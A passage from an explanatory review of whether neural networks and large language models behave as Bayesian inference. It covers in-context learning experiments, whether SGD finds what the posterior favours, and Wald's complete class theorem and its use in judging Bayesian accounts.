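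The researchers worked out the fractal from the source, trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol, and recorded its activations. A two-dimensional projection of those activations closely resembled the fractal. Agarwal and colleagues found a simpler pattern in Mamba, an architecture that processes a sequence through a running summary. After they trained it on data generated from five hidden states, its final-layer activations formed five clusters, according to which state was most probable.

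The fractal is good evidence because it is so specific and was derived from the theory independently of the network. However, any network that predicts such a source well must separate histories with different futures, so we should expect the information to be present. The result is informative because a simple projection recovers that information, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it. A stronger test would be to alter the activations along the projection and check whether the forecasts change as Bayes' rule implies.

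### When a model memorises and when it generalises

A mixture of two coins has an obvious prior, but a training set of 1,000 coins with random biases allows two priors, a narrow one covering only those coins and a broad one covering every possible bias. The narrow prior gives the lower loss on the training distribution, so by the derivation the network should adopt it. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues found that this often doesn't happen. They trained transformers on many regression problems, each of which required inferring a linear rule from examples. As the number of training rules grew, the networks switched from behaving as if only those rules existed to behaving as if any rule were possible, according to the summary in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026).

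Some researchers called this behaviour non-Bayesian. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that it depends on the prior over methods of prediction. In their account, a network's forecast is a weighted average of a memorising predictor M, which has the narrow prior, and a generalising predictor G, which has the broad one:

$$q = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C$$

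Here η is the log-odds of M over G, and σ converts it to a probability. N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is than G's. C is a penalty for M's greater complexity. The researchers estimate it by compressing the code and data for each predictor and raising the file sizes to a power β. They choose α, β and γ to fit the network's behaviour.

This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in singular learning theory. Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, and the network generalises. With more steps, that advantage grows and the network may start to memorise, as Carroll's regression networks did. More training sources make M more complex and delay the change. If α were 0.5, doubling C while keeping ΔL the same would quadruple the number of steps before M dominates.

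Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to saved networks from 11 training runs, then compared the formula with both these networks and others not used in the fit. They repeated this for regression, a classification task and drawing coloured balls from urns, covering 72 combinations of task and settings. For regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. It also implied that the time before memorisation should grow faster than linearly with the number of sources. Most of the measured times agreed, but the last two did not, which the researchers attribute to the learning-rate schedule. They dispute one of Raventós's conclusions because their urn networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when there were many sources.

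This is a substantial success for a Bayesian account, because it relates the networks' behaviour to the design of their training data without looking at the weights. But someone had to identify the two predictors first. The comparison also covers only sequences from the training sources, so it doesn't show what the networks would do with the equivalent of 20 tails.

Comparing forecasts can also fail to reveal which posterior a network has. Suppose one model assigns probability 1 to a coin being fair, and another assigns equal probability to the coin being two-headed or two-tailed. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. But if each model generates a long series of tosses, the first will produce a mix of heads and tails, while the second will produce all heads or all tails.

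Aswadi and colleagues use this idea to recover a network's implicit prior and posterior. They have the network continue the same prompt many times and record the share of heads in each completed sequence. The distribution of those shares approximates the posterior, or the prior if the prompt is empty. For a transformer trained on coins drawn from a flat prior, the method recovered a nearly flat prior. After a prompt of 5 heads and 27 tails, the shares closely followed Beta(6,28), the correct posterior. The switch between narrow and broad priors also appeared in this test, so it isn't an artefact of comparing forecasts.

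### Prompts from outside the mixture

A posterior may not exist for an unfamiliar prompt. If training included only two-headed and two-tailed coins, a prompt of one head and one tail would have zero probability under both. Bayes' rule would then divide zero by zero, but a network would still produce a forecast.

Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, studied such cases in small transformers. On prompts from outside the training mixture, the networks were less prone than exact inference to settle on a single source. This behaviour resembled a tempered posterior, which may help when every hypothesis is wrong. The networks could also combine familiar rules in new ways when the posterior was undefined. A companion paper, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, suggests that the networks had learned general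 algorithms instead of only fitting the mixture.

Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no generalised form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data explains this. The network's real prior may be broader than the mixture, as it was for Raventós's networks, but a defender of the Bayesian view would need to specify that prior beforehand. Otherwise, it could be chosen to fit whatever the network does.

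Feder and Urbanke obtained the opposite result with a different kind of unfamiliar input. They trained a transformer on sequences drawn from 64 symbols, each of which stood for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8. The two numbers changed independently. They then tested it on sequences with the symbols scrambled, so that the two numbers in the original code were no longer independent. A Bayesian calculation that still assumes independence can't learn the new pattern, however long the sequence, and the size of the permanent loss can be calculated from the sources. In one version, the predicted loss was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian calculation was losing 2.299 bits per symbol and the transformer 2.309.

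The transformer therefore made even the mistake that its training assumptions implied, and the researchers could calculate the size of that mistake without running the model. In another test, they replaced the rules for one or both numbers a quarter of the way through a sequence. Changing both should increase the loss twice as much as changing one, which implied an extra loss of 0.345 bits at the end of the sequence, and they measured 0.350 bits.

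These results are compatible with Ujváry's, since the derivation allows a network to do either. They may differ because scrambling leaves every symbol familiar and the posterior well defined, so the counting procedure from training still runs. But nobody has a general rule for predicting which unfamiliar prompts a network will treat in a Bayesian way. Feder and Urbanke themselves warn that a matching loss "does not establish posterior computation".

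### Large language models

The inference account of in-context learning began with language models. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, proposed that a model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in its prompt, and supported this with training data from a mixture of hidden Markov models. For ordinary text, the concept might be a topic, a format or a persona. But nobody can list the sources of a web-sized training set or their probabilities, so there is no exact posterior to compare with the model's output. There are still signs of a prior, such as GPT-4 doing better on some tasks when the right answer is a probable piece of text.

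Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a property that every Bayesian model of repeated, interchangeable observations must have, whatever its prior. Imagining more data should not change the forecast on average. With the two coins, the forecast after three heads is 0.841. If the model imagines another toss, the forecast rises to 0.865 after a head and falls to 0.715 after a tail. Weighted by the chances of each toss, the average is

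$$0.841 \times 0.865 + 0.159 \times 0.715 \approx 0.841$$

This is the martingale property. A model that violates it is changing its forecasts because of data that it made up.

The researchers gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, then had each model generate more tosses. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian calculation, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations were more common over 100 generated tosses. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property on data from a Gaussian distribution, and both models tested on a medical example written in words also violated it. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank too slowly as they were given more tosses.

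Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their evidence rules out exact inference that treats the tosses as interchangeable, but order matters in ordinary text, where a list of tosses might turn into a pattern or another topic. A Bayesian who allowed for those possibilities would violate the property too. Small errors also build up, as the researchers acknowledge. A model with a 1% chance of error at each toss has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 tosses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained further to follow instructions, and the log-loss derivation doesn't apply to that training.

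Other evidence suggests that general-purpose models follow Bayes' rule only loosely. In 2024, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* reported that Google's Gemma 2 models did not get better at recommending flights as they learned more about a user's preferences. Dalal and colleagues found that newer frontier models moved their forecasts in the right direction on the matching tasks, but with errors roughly 55 times those of a small network trained for the purpose. That figure is imprecise because the researchers could see only part of each model's forecast.

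### Carrying out an inference on request

A model that behaves as if it infers the source of a prompt may be unable to state a posterior. For example, Feder and Urbanke's coin networks, which had about 117,000 weights, could output only the probability of the next toss. Conversely, a language model may be able to apply Bayes' rule to a problem in its prompt even if its ordinary next-word predictions don't follow the rule.

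Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this second ability in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior, the probability of every result and the results so far, and the model had to state the probability of each class. When models had to answer immediately, their stated probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. The models also chose which experiment to run next. By the end, they gave the true class a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

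When the researchers let newer models write out their reasoning first, the answers were almost exact, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, matched the program. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly and made only occasional arithmetic errors. The improvement came from the written calculation, where the prior and likelihood are explicit and a reader can check each step, so it doesn't show that the models' immediate predictions had become more Bayesian.

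The stated probabilities also depended on whether the questions were asked in the same chat. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain rating. When they asked in separate chats, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half the cases for nearly every combination of model and rule of probability. When they asked within one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. The models could make their answers consistent with earlier ones in the same chat, but they apparently did not use a single set of probabilities across chats.

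In a harder version of the protein task, the probabilities of the results had no formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian program when it could run Python code. Without that tool, models' responses called for a simulation but sometimes contained invented output, so the posterior could be made up even when the prior and likelihood were stated correctly.

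## Does gradient descent find what the posterior favours?

Singular learning theory and the account based on random weights both describe a posterior, but engineers don't sample networks from a posterior. They start from random weights, run SGD or a variant of it, and stop when the results are good enough. If that procedure tends to find different networks from the ones the posterior favours, even an exact calculation of the posterior won't describe the networks that engineers train.

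### Descent with added noise

For neural networks in general, there is one procedure whose results match the posterior exactly. Let U(w) be the total training loss minus the logarithm of the prior, so that the posterior is proportional to e^(−U(w)). Each step moves the weights downhill on U and adds random noise:

$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon \nabla U(w) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon T}\;\zeta$$

This is Langevin sampling, where ε is the step size, ζ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for every weight, and T is a temperature.

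To see why it works, imagine a large crowd of networks that all follow this rule, with density p(w) in weight space. The downhill steps carry the crowd towards low U, which gives a flow of −p∇U. The noise spreads the crowd from dense places to empty ones, which gives a flow of −T∇p. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

$$p\,\nabla U + T\,\nabla p = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(w) \propto e^{-U(w)/T}$$

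At T = 1 this is the posterior, and at other temperatures it is a tempered posterior of the kind that Wenzel's team studied.

We can check this with the faulty scale. After 100 readings with an average of 10.5 grams, the posterior for the mass m has a standard deviation of 0.1, so U is 50(m − 10.5)² plus a constant. Ordinary gradient descent converges to 10.5. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1, each Langevin step removes 1% of the distance to 10.5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.014. The variance v converges to the solution of v = 0.99²v + 0.0002, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1003, slightly above 0.1 because the step size is finite. If a run starts at m = 0, the effect of the starting point becomes negligible after about 700 steps.

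In a network, weight decay supplies the prior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) works out the correspondence for squared error. With weight decay of strength γ, the prior on each weight has variance T/γ and the assumed noise in the outputs has variance T/2. Because T increases with the added noise, the same weight decay implies a wider prior when that noise is larger.

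Langevin training can take too long to reach equilibrium. U is a sum over all the training examples, so with 50,000 of them, a ridge where the average loss is only 0.0004 higher is 20 units high. At T = 1, crossing it takes very roughly e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as long as moving around within a valley. Some proofs show that Langevin training converges to the posterior, but according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), most of them contain an unspecified constant or cover only special regimes. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for one family of wide networks, a suitable temperature leads to the equations of the best possible Bayesian predictor, assuming that training settles into a steady state.

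### What ordinary training changes

| | Langevin sampling | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, equally large in every direction | Comes from the choice of batch, so it depends on the data and the current weights |
| Duration | Long enough to forget the starting weights | Whatever the budget allows |
| Step size | The same for every weight | Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step using its recent gradients |
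| Stopping | Any late position is a valid sample | Often ends once the network fits the training data or held-out error stops improving |

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that if the batch noise were equally large in every direction, SGD would behave like Langevin sampling with a temperature proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Doubling both would then leave the temperature unchanged. The two-weight model is far from this case because its training examples are all identical, so every batch gives the same gradient and there is no noise. SGD never changes the difference between the two weights, while Langevin noise would make that difference vary randomly until its distribution matched the prior.

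Many SGD runs taken together can still resemble the posterior. Suppose each run of the two-weight model starts from Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1. Training doesn't change the difference between the two weights, so the predictions for the input (1, 0) have a standard deviation of 0.7 across runs, the same as in the exact posterior. Alexander Matthews and colleagues proved in 2017 that for linear regression, gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights produces exact posterior samples. The match requires the starting distribution to equal the prior, and weight decay would break it by shrinking the difference to zero in every run. No such theorem covers deep networks in general, but the example shows how training could approximate a posterior without coming near equilibrium.

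Replacing the batch noise with Gaussian noise of a similar structure makes SGD easier to analyse, but can change which solution it reaches. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) compares SGD, this Gaussian version and noiseless descent in simplified models. The three follow different paths in the limit of many dimensions and may settle in different minima.

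### A million trained networks

The Oxford group tested the match by counting. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, whose subtitle answers "Well, almost", proceeded as follows in their main experiment:

1. They took 10,000 MNIST digits for training and 100 for testing, and asked networks only whether each digit was odd or even. They defined a function as the string of 100 labels that a network gives to the test digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, such strings.
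2. They trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, from different random weights. They stopped each one as soon as it classified every training digit correctly, then counted how often each string appeared.
3. To approximate the posterior, they used the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network. They drew a million sets of outputs from its posterior, turned them into labels and counted again.

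The two methods shared 913 strings, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's draws. A few dozen strings made up 90% of the probability under either method. For these strings, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average probability of a possible string is about 10⁻³⁰.

Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. If every digit had an independent 1.6% chance of a wrong label, about 20% of the strings would be entirely correct, whatever the method. But Mingard and colleagues also found that strings with mistakes had similar probabilities under both methods, so SGD and the Gaussian process mostly tended to mislabel the same digits. They also found strong correlations between the two methods' probabilities when they used other architectures, several other optimisers, and datasets of clothing pictures and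 film reviews. When they added a layer that helps with images, the probability of one nearly perfect string rose under both methods.

The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent itself in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, did less well. The strings sampled from it accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

The two methods agreed much less when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The strings common to both still covered 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. The networks' average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The optimiser's settings also affected the error. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the step size then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches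 lowered the error. A Gaussian process has no batch size or step size, so it can't account for these changes.

### When the Gaussian process predicts worse

A Gaussian process that predicts worse than the trained network seems a poor explanation of the network's success. The results from 2020 are mixed. The Gaussian process had a lower error than SGD on the digits (1.61% against 1.88%), but a higher error than the trained networks on a small ionosphere dataset (5.41% against 4.59%). On larger collections of photographs, well-tuned convolutional networks usually beat the corresponding Gaussian processes, which cannot learn features.

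The best reply is to separate two questions, as Mingard and colleagues do: why networks with more weights than examples generalise at all, and how tuning makes them generalise better. On the ionosphere data, a function chosen at random from those that fit the training data would have an error of about 50%. The Gaussian process reduces this to 5.41%, and training accounts for less than one further percentage point, which is a convincing answer to the first question.

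Mingard and colleagues expect SGD to match the posterior because the functions that fit the data occupy vastly different amounts of weight space. If one function occupies 10²⁰ times as much as another, SGD would need an enormous bias towards the smaller one to find it more often. The match broke down with randomised labels, where the posterior was spread much more evenly, which supports this reasoning. But two functions that fit the training data may occupy similar amounts of weight space. Even a modest bias in the optimiser can then determine which one it finds, so the posterior is less helpful for predicting what one network will do with an unfamiliar input.

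The white cat is such a case. In the classifier with one input for shape and three for colour, one third of the weight settings that fit the dark cats and white dogs called a white cat a cat. Now train the same classifier by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, starting from the same Gaussian distribution. Each training picture pushes all four weights up by the same amount c, which changes the scores for the two kinds of cat by

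$$\text{dark cat: } +4c, \qquad \text{white cat: } -2c$$

Half the networks already fit the data at their starting weights, and one third of these get the white cat right. If training stops as soon as a network fits, the other half end exactly on the boundary for dark cats, where their score for the white cat is equally likely to be positive or negative. Overall, 5/12 of the networks (42%) get the white cat right. If training continues until every weight has risen by 2, nearly all the networks fit, but only 2.3% of them get the white cat right.

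A posterior that counts every perfect fit equally stays at 33% no matter when training stops. One based on the cross-entropy loss would lean further towards "dog", but it doesn't depend on the stopping time either.

### Training without gradients

If the shape of weight space matters more than the optimiser, networks trained without gradients should still generalise. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a method called guess and check. The computer draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and starts again if the network gets any training example wrong. This samples exactly from a posterior with a flat prior and a likelihood of 1 or 0.

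Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an early image network, with just over 10,000 weights to separate two classes of digits or photographs after seeing 2 to 32 examples. The network was flexible enough to fit the training examples and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, but guess and check reached about the same test accuracy as SGD.

The comparison holds only between networks with the same training loss, measured after rescaling the weights of each layer. All the networks had perfect training accuracy, but most of the guessed ones had a higher loss than SGD would reach, and networks with a lower loss did better on the test. Chiang and colleagues say SGD would have performed much better than the guessed networks if they hadn't sorted the networks by loss. So SGD did help, by reaching low-loss solutions that random guessing rarely finds.

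Guessing also quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If random networks labelled images as if by coin toss, only one in 4.3 billion would fit 32 examples. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that change the weights at random or one at a time. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the searches look near the best solution so far, so they don't sample from the posterior either. The researchers accept that these runs don't directly support their hypothesis.

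Theory gives a divided answer about larger networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider networks drawn uniformly from all the weight settings that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can already represent the true rule. There are then very many ways to set the weights of a larger network, of width W and depth D, so that it does nearly the same thing. They prove that the error of a random perfect fit is at most of the order of

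$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

for n examples, leaving out logarithms and constants. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights.

The bound gets weaker as W increases. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check does generalise worse as layers get wider in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network in which the layers are matrices multiplied together. In this setting, guess and check becomes provably worse than gradient descent as width increases, but it improves as the number of layers grows. Gradient descent can therefore supply a useful bias for wide networks that random sampling lacks.

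### Regions that training can reach

In singular learning theory, the posterior can jump from one solution to another as the number of examples grows. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen, Daniel Murfet and colleagues compared these Bayesian transitions with dynamical ones, in which the weights move between solutions during a single training run on fixed data. In a toy network, both kinds of transition involved the same solutions. SGD tended to move from simple, inaccurate solutions to more complex and accurate ones, much as the posterior does with more data. But training steps don't add data, and the resemblance may not hold in other settings.

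Grokking shows that gradient descent can take a long time to find the solution the posterior favours. A network that groks fits its training data early but predicts new cases badly until, much later, it suddenly improves. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied this in two-layer networks that learn modular arithmetic. The data don't change during training, so neither does the posterior, which in their account favours the general solution from the beginning. A network stopped before it improves would therefore have very low posterior probability. Estimates of the local learning coefficient λ tracked the onset of generalisation, but the theory doesn't predict when SGD will leave the memorising solution.

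Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to build this limited access into the posterior. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are much easier to reach than others. Within a region where the geometry is roughly constant, they derive a steady state of the form

$$p(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/D}$$

where L is the average loss on m examples and D measures how freely the weights move in that region. D depends on λ and on how quickly SGD visits new weights. If D were 1/m, the right-hand side would be exactly the likelihood. Otherwise the result is a tempered version of it, with a temperature that varies from region to region, so SGD can concentrate in some places more heavily than the posterior does.

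To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD visited one cluster more often than a Langevin sampler did. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions were almost identical. However, they chose one constant in the correction to best fit the SGD results, which makes the agreement less impressive. The derivation is for plain SGD with large batches, not Adam, and assumes that a steady state exists.

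They did measure how weights move in larger models, and the results cast some doubt on that last assumption. In a language model with a million weights, the distance moved grew roughly as the cube root of training time, so going twice as far took eight times as many steps. In a standard image network, the exponent was 0.004, so the weights had practically stopped. Such a network may be in equilibrium locally, but it is not sampling distant solutions.

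*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how Langevin noise moves a network's weights along a set of zero-loss solutions once the network fits perfectly. Take a loss of w₁⁴w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions form two crossing lines. λ is 1/2 on the line w₂ = 0 and 1/4 on the line w₁ = 0, because a fourth power is flatter near zero than a square, so more of the nearby weights have low loss. In the limit of very small steps, a process that starts on the line w₂ = 0 should drift towards the crossing, move onto the line w₁ = 0, where λ is lower, and never return.

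This suggests how noisy training could come to prefer the same solutions as the posterior, but only among those it can reach by moving continuously through perfect fits, so the starting point still matters. Larsson assumes equal noise in every direction and a smooth loss, which excludes many common networks. He leaves open whether the process converges to the limit he describes.

Lavie and colleagues found a further problem in the order of two limits. Letting training run forever and then removing the noise leads to the best solution overall, because while there is any noise, the process eventually escapes from every local minimum. Removing the noise first and then training forever can leave the network stuck. In symbols,

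$$\lim_{T\to 0}\;\lim_{t\to\infty} \quad\text{and}\quad \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{T\to 0}$$

need not give the same answer. Bayesian theories use the order on the left, and ordinary training is closer to the one on the right.

Lavie and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained a single attention layer to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. With standard attention, their posterior implied a sudden jump to copying at about 300 training sequences. Every network they trained with Adam reached the best solution, and the jump came where the theory predicted. With a simplified linear form of attention, the Adam runs split into two groups with different losses, and the researchers kept only the lower-loss group when they compared training with theory. Selecting by loss rather than by agreement with the theory is fair, but the posterior could not have given the share of runs that got stuck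 at the higher loss. Nobody can apply this filter to a large model that is trained only once, because the best solution is unknown.

### A test on a large model

All these comparisons between training and a posterior involve small networks or very small problems. The digit networks were tested on only 100 images, and Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling that number would roughly square the number of runs needed. The experiments with pure guessing used at most 32 training examples. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with a posterior only on the two crescents, and Lavie's network had one layer. None of these experiments tested the networks on kinds of input that were missing from training, where the choice between equally good fits has the largest effect.

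A decisive experiment on a large model would not need a posterior over all its weights:

1. Take a language model with billions of weights, freeze them, and add a few million new ones to train. Sommer and Rügamer report samplers that handle more than that. Use one distribution as both the prior and the source of starting values for the new weights.
2. Choose training examples that fit two rules equally well, and write down several new kinds of input on which the rules disagree.
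3. Run Langevin samplers from widely separated starting points until their answers agree. Publish the share of posterior samples that follow each rule on each kind of input.
4. Train 500 copies with SGD and 500 with Adam, save each copy at several stopping times, and count how many follow each rule.

With 500 copies, each share would have a standard error of about two percentage points, small enough to tell 33% from 42%. If the counts matched the published shares for both optimisers and at every stopping time, researchers could forecast behaviour from the posterior and ignore the details of training. If the counts shifted with the optimiser or the stopping time, as they do for the white cat, a forecast would also have to account for the path of training. The samplers might also never agree with one another, which would leave researchers without a posterior to forecast from.

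## When does a Bayesian account make a testable prediction?

Nobody can yet compute the posterior over all the weights of a large language model, so people who call such a model Bayesian are usually describing its behaviour. They observe what it does, then propose a prior under which Bayes' rule would give the same answers. But Abraham Wald's complete class theorem implies that almost any sensible behaviour is consistent with Bayes' rule under some prior, so we may learn almost nothing about the model by finding one afterwards.

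### Wald's theorem

Suppose an inspector tests one part from a batch and then approves or rejects the whole batch. In a good batch, 10% of parts fail the test, and in a bad batch, 50% do. Every wrong decision has a loss of 1. The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss, which depends on whether the batch is good or bad.

| Rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad | Prior probability of a bad batch that makes the rule best |
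|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 1 | Up to 1/6 |
| Approve if the part passes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/6 to 9/14 |
| Reject everything | 1 | 0 | 9/14 or more |
| Approve if the part fails | 0.9 | 0.5 | None |

One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is sometimes lower. For example, approving a batch only if its part passes dominates approving it only if its part fails. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, and it is a Bayes rule if it has the lowest average risk under some prior. If the batch is bad with probability π, the first three rules have average risks of π, 0.1 + 0.4π and 1 − π, which gives the last column.

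In *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, Duanmu and Roy (2016) give the theorem for a finite number of possible states and finite losses. Under these conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule whose prior gives each state positive probability is admissible. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains this geometrically. If we plot each rule's risks as a point, the admissible rules lie on the lower edge of the region that all the rules cover. The slope of a line that touches the edge at one of these points corresponds to a prior.

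The theorem needs more conditions when there are infinitely many states, such as every failure rate from 0 to 1. Duanmu and Roy prove that every admissible rule is still a Bayes rule if the set of states is compact (for ordinary numbers, bounded and including its end points) and the risks vary continuously. Otherwise, an admissible rule may be only the limit of a sequence of Bayes rules, or may require a "prior" that adds up to infinity instead of 1. Charles Stein found that such limits can be inadmissible.

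### Support for Bayes, or an excuse for anything

Statisticians first used the theorem as an argument for Bayesian methods. Wald (1947) stated in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under some weak conditions, for any non-Bayesian rule there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well, whatever the true state. According to *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?*, this revived interest in Bayesian methods in the 1950s. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) concludes that, given a convex loss and two further conditions, non-Bayesian estimators cannot be optimal.

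This is a good reason to avoid rules that no prior could justify, but it doesn't help in choosing a prior. The inspector who approves everything is using a Bayes rule, yet if half the batches are bad, the average risk is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for an inspector who follows the test. A frequentist could instead minimise the worst-case risk by rejecting the batch whatever the test shows two times in seven, and otherwise following the test. This gives a risk of 0.36 for either kind of batch and requires no prior, although it is a Bayes rule for π = 9/14. The theorem also assumes that the true state is on the list, so it offers no protection against misspecification.

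We can also use the theorem to explain behaviour we have already observed. *What is value*, an article on the neuroscience of decisions, points out that any admissible behaviour is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function, and that the pair may not be unique. The inspector who approves every batch may believe that bad batches are rare, or may believe that half of them are bad but consider approving a bad batch less than a fifth as costly as rejecting a good one. The decisions are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which belief the inspector holds.

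*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* drops the admissibility condition and suggests that any behaviour, including pathological behaviour, is optimal under some prior. This is false for the costs in the table, because no prior makes it optimal to approve only the batches whose part fails.

For a neural network that labels pictures, however, admissibility rules out almost nothing. Let the states be all the possible ways to label a finite collection of pictures, and suppose the network learns the correct labels of a fixed training set. Any label it then gives a new picture is correct in some state, and any rule that answers differently does worse in that state, so no other rule can dominate the network's. A network that calls a white cat a dog is therefore Bayesian under some prior, as are a network that calls it a cat and one that fits the training set perfectly but mislabels every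 new animal.

### The same dispute about human minds

Psychologists argued about when a Bayesian account is testable before large language models existed. Many had reported that people perceive, read and reason in a nearly optimal Bayesian way. Bowers and Davis objected in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers could adjust the priors, likelihoods and loss functions until almost any behaviour looked optimal.

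One of their examples is an illusion of speed. Objects often seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this with a prior that favours slow movement and has more influence when low contrast weakens the evidence. They admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers later found that fast objects can seem to move even faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the Bayesian model could fit this too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds, so the model can accommodate both the illusion and its opposite.

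The loss function is just as flexible. Goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes, but nearly all of them jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued that jumping early is optimal if a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after jumping. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, that would have been optimal too, given the ordinary aim of saving penalties.

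In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made the related complaint that much of this research tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, ignoring how the mind and brain work. *The imaginary fundamentalists*, by Chater, Goodman and colleagues, replied that no such fundamentalists existed, and that Bayesian researchers do study mechanisms and compare rival models. The commentary *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) argued that the problem extends beyond Bayesian work, since people often call judgements rational only once they know the results.

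Thomas Griffiths, who co-wrote the reply to Jones and Love, has since helped to apply Bayesian models to AI. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which he also co-wrote, uses three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying any system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers its physical parts, which for a network are its weights and units. A Bayesian account usually belongs to the computational level, so it can be useful even if the network only roughly approximates Bayes' rule, much as aerodynamics helps explain the shape of a bird's wing without describing its muscles.

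On this view, departures from the ideal are also informative, and Ku and colleagues treat them as clues to the procedure that produces a model's answers. For example, the probabilities that GPT-4 gives for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but their sums systematically differ from 1 in a pattern that resembles human errors.

This is a good reply to the complaint about mechanisms, but it doesn't answer the charge of fitting after the fact. A departure from the ideal can be informative only if the ideal stays fixed, because a researcher who changes the prior whenever behaviour doesn't match it will never find a departure. Dalal and colleagues, for example, set the prior themselves when they generated their matching tasks, so they couldn't explain away the networks' errors on relabelled numbers by choosing a different prior.

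The prior therefore has to come from something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. For the speed illusion, someone could film ordinary scenes, measure how fast things move, and use those measurements as the prior. For a network, the prior could come from the design of the training data or from sampling random weights. For a language model, it could also come from how often words and numbers appear in text.

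### Counting to 29

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used text frequencies in this way to predict mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word would still be influenced by that training when someone asked it to count or decode a cipher. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

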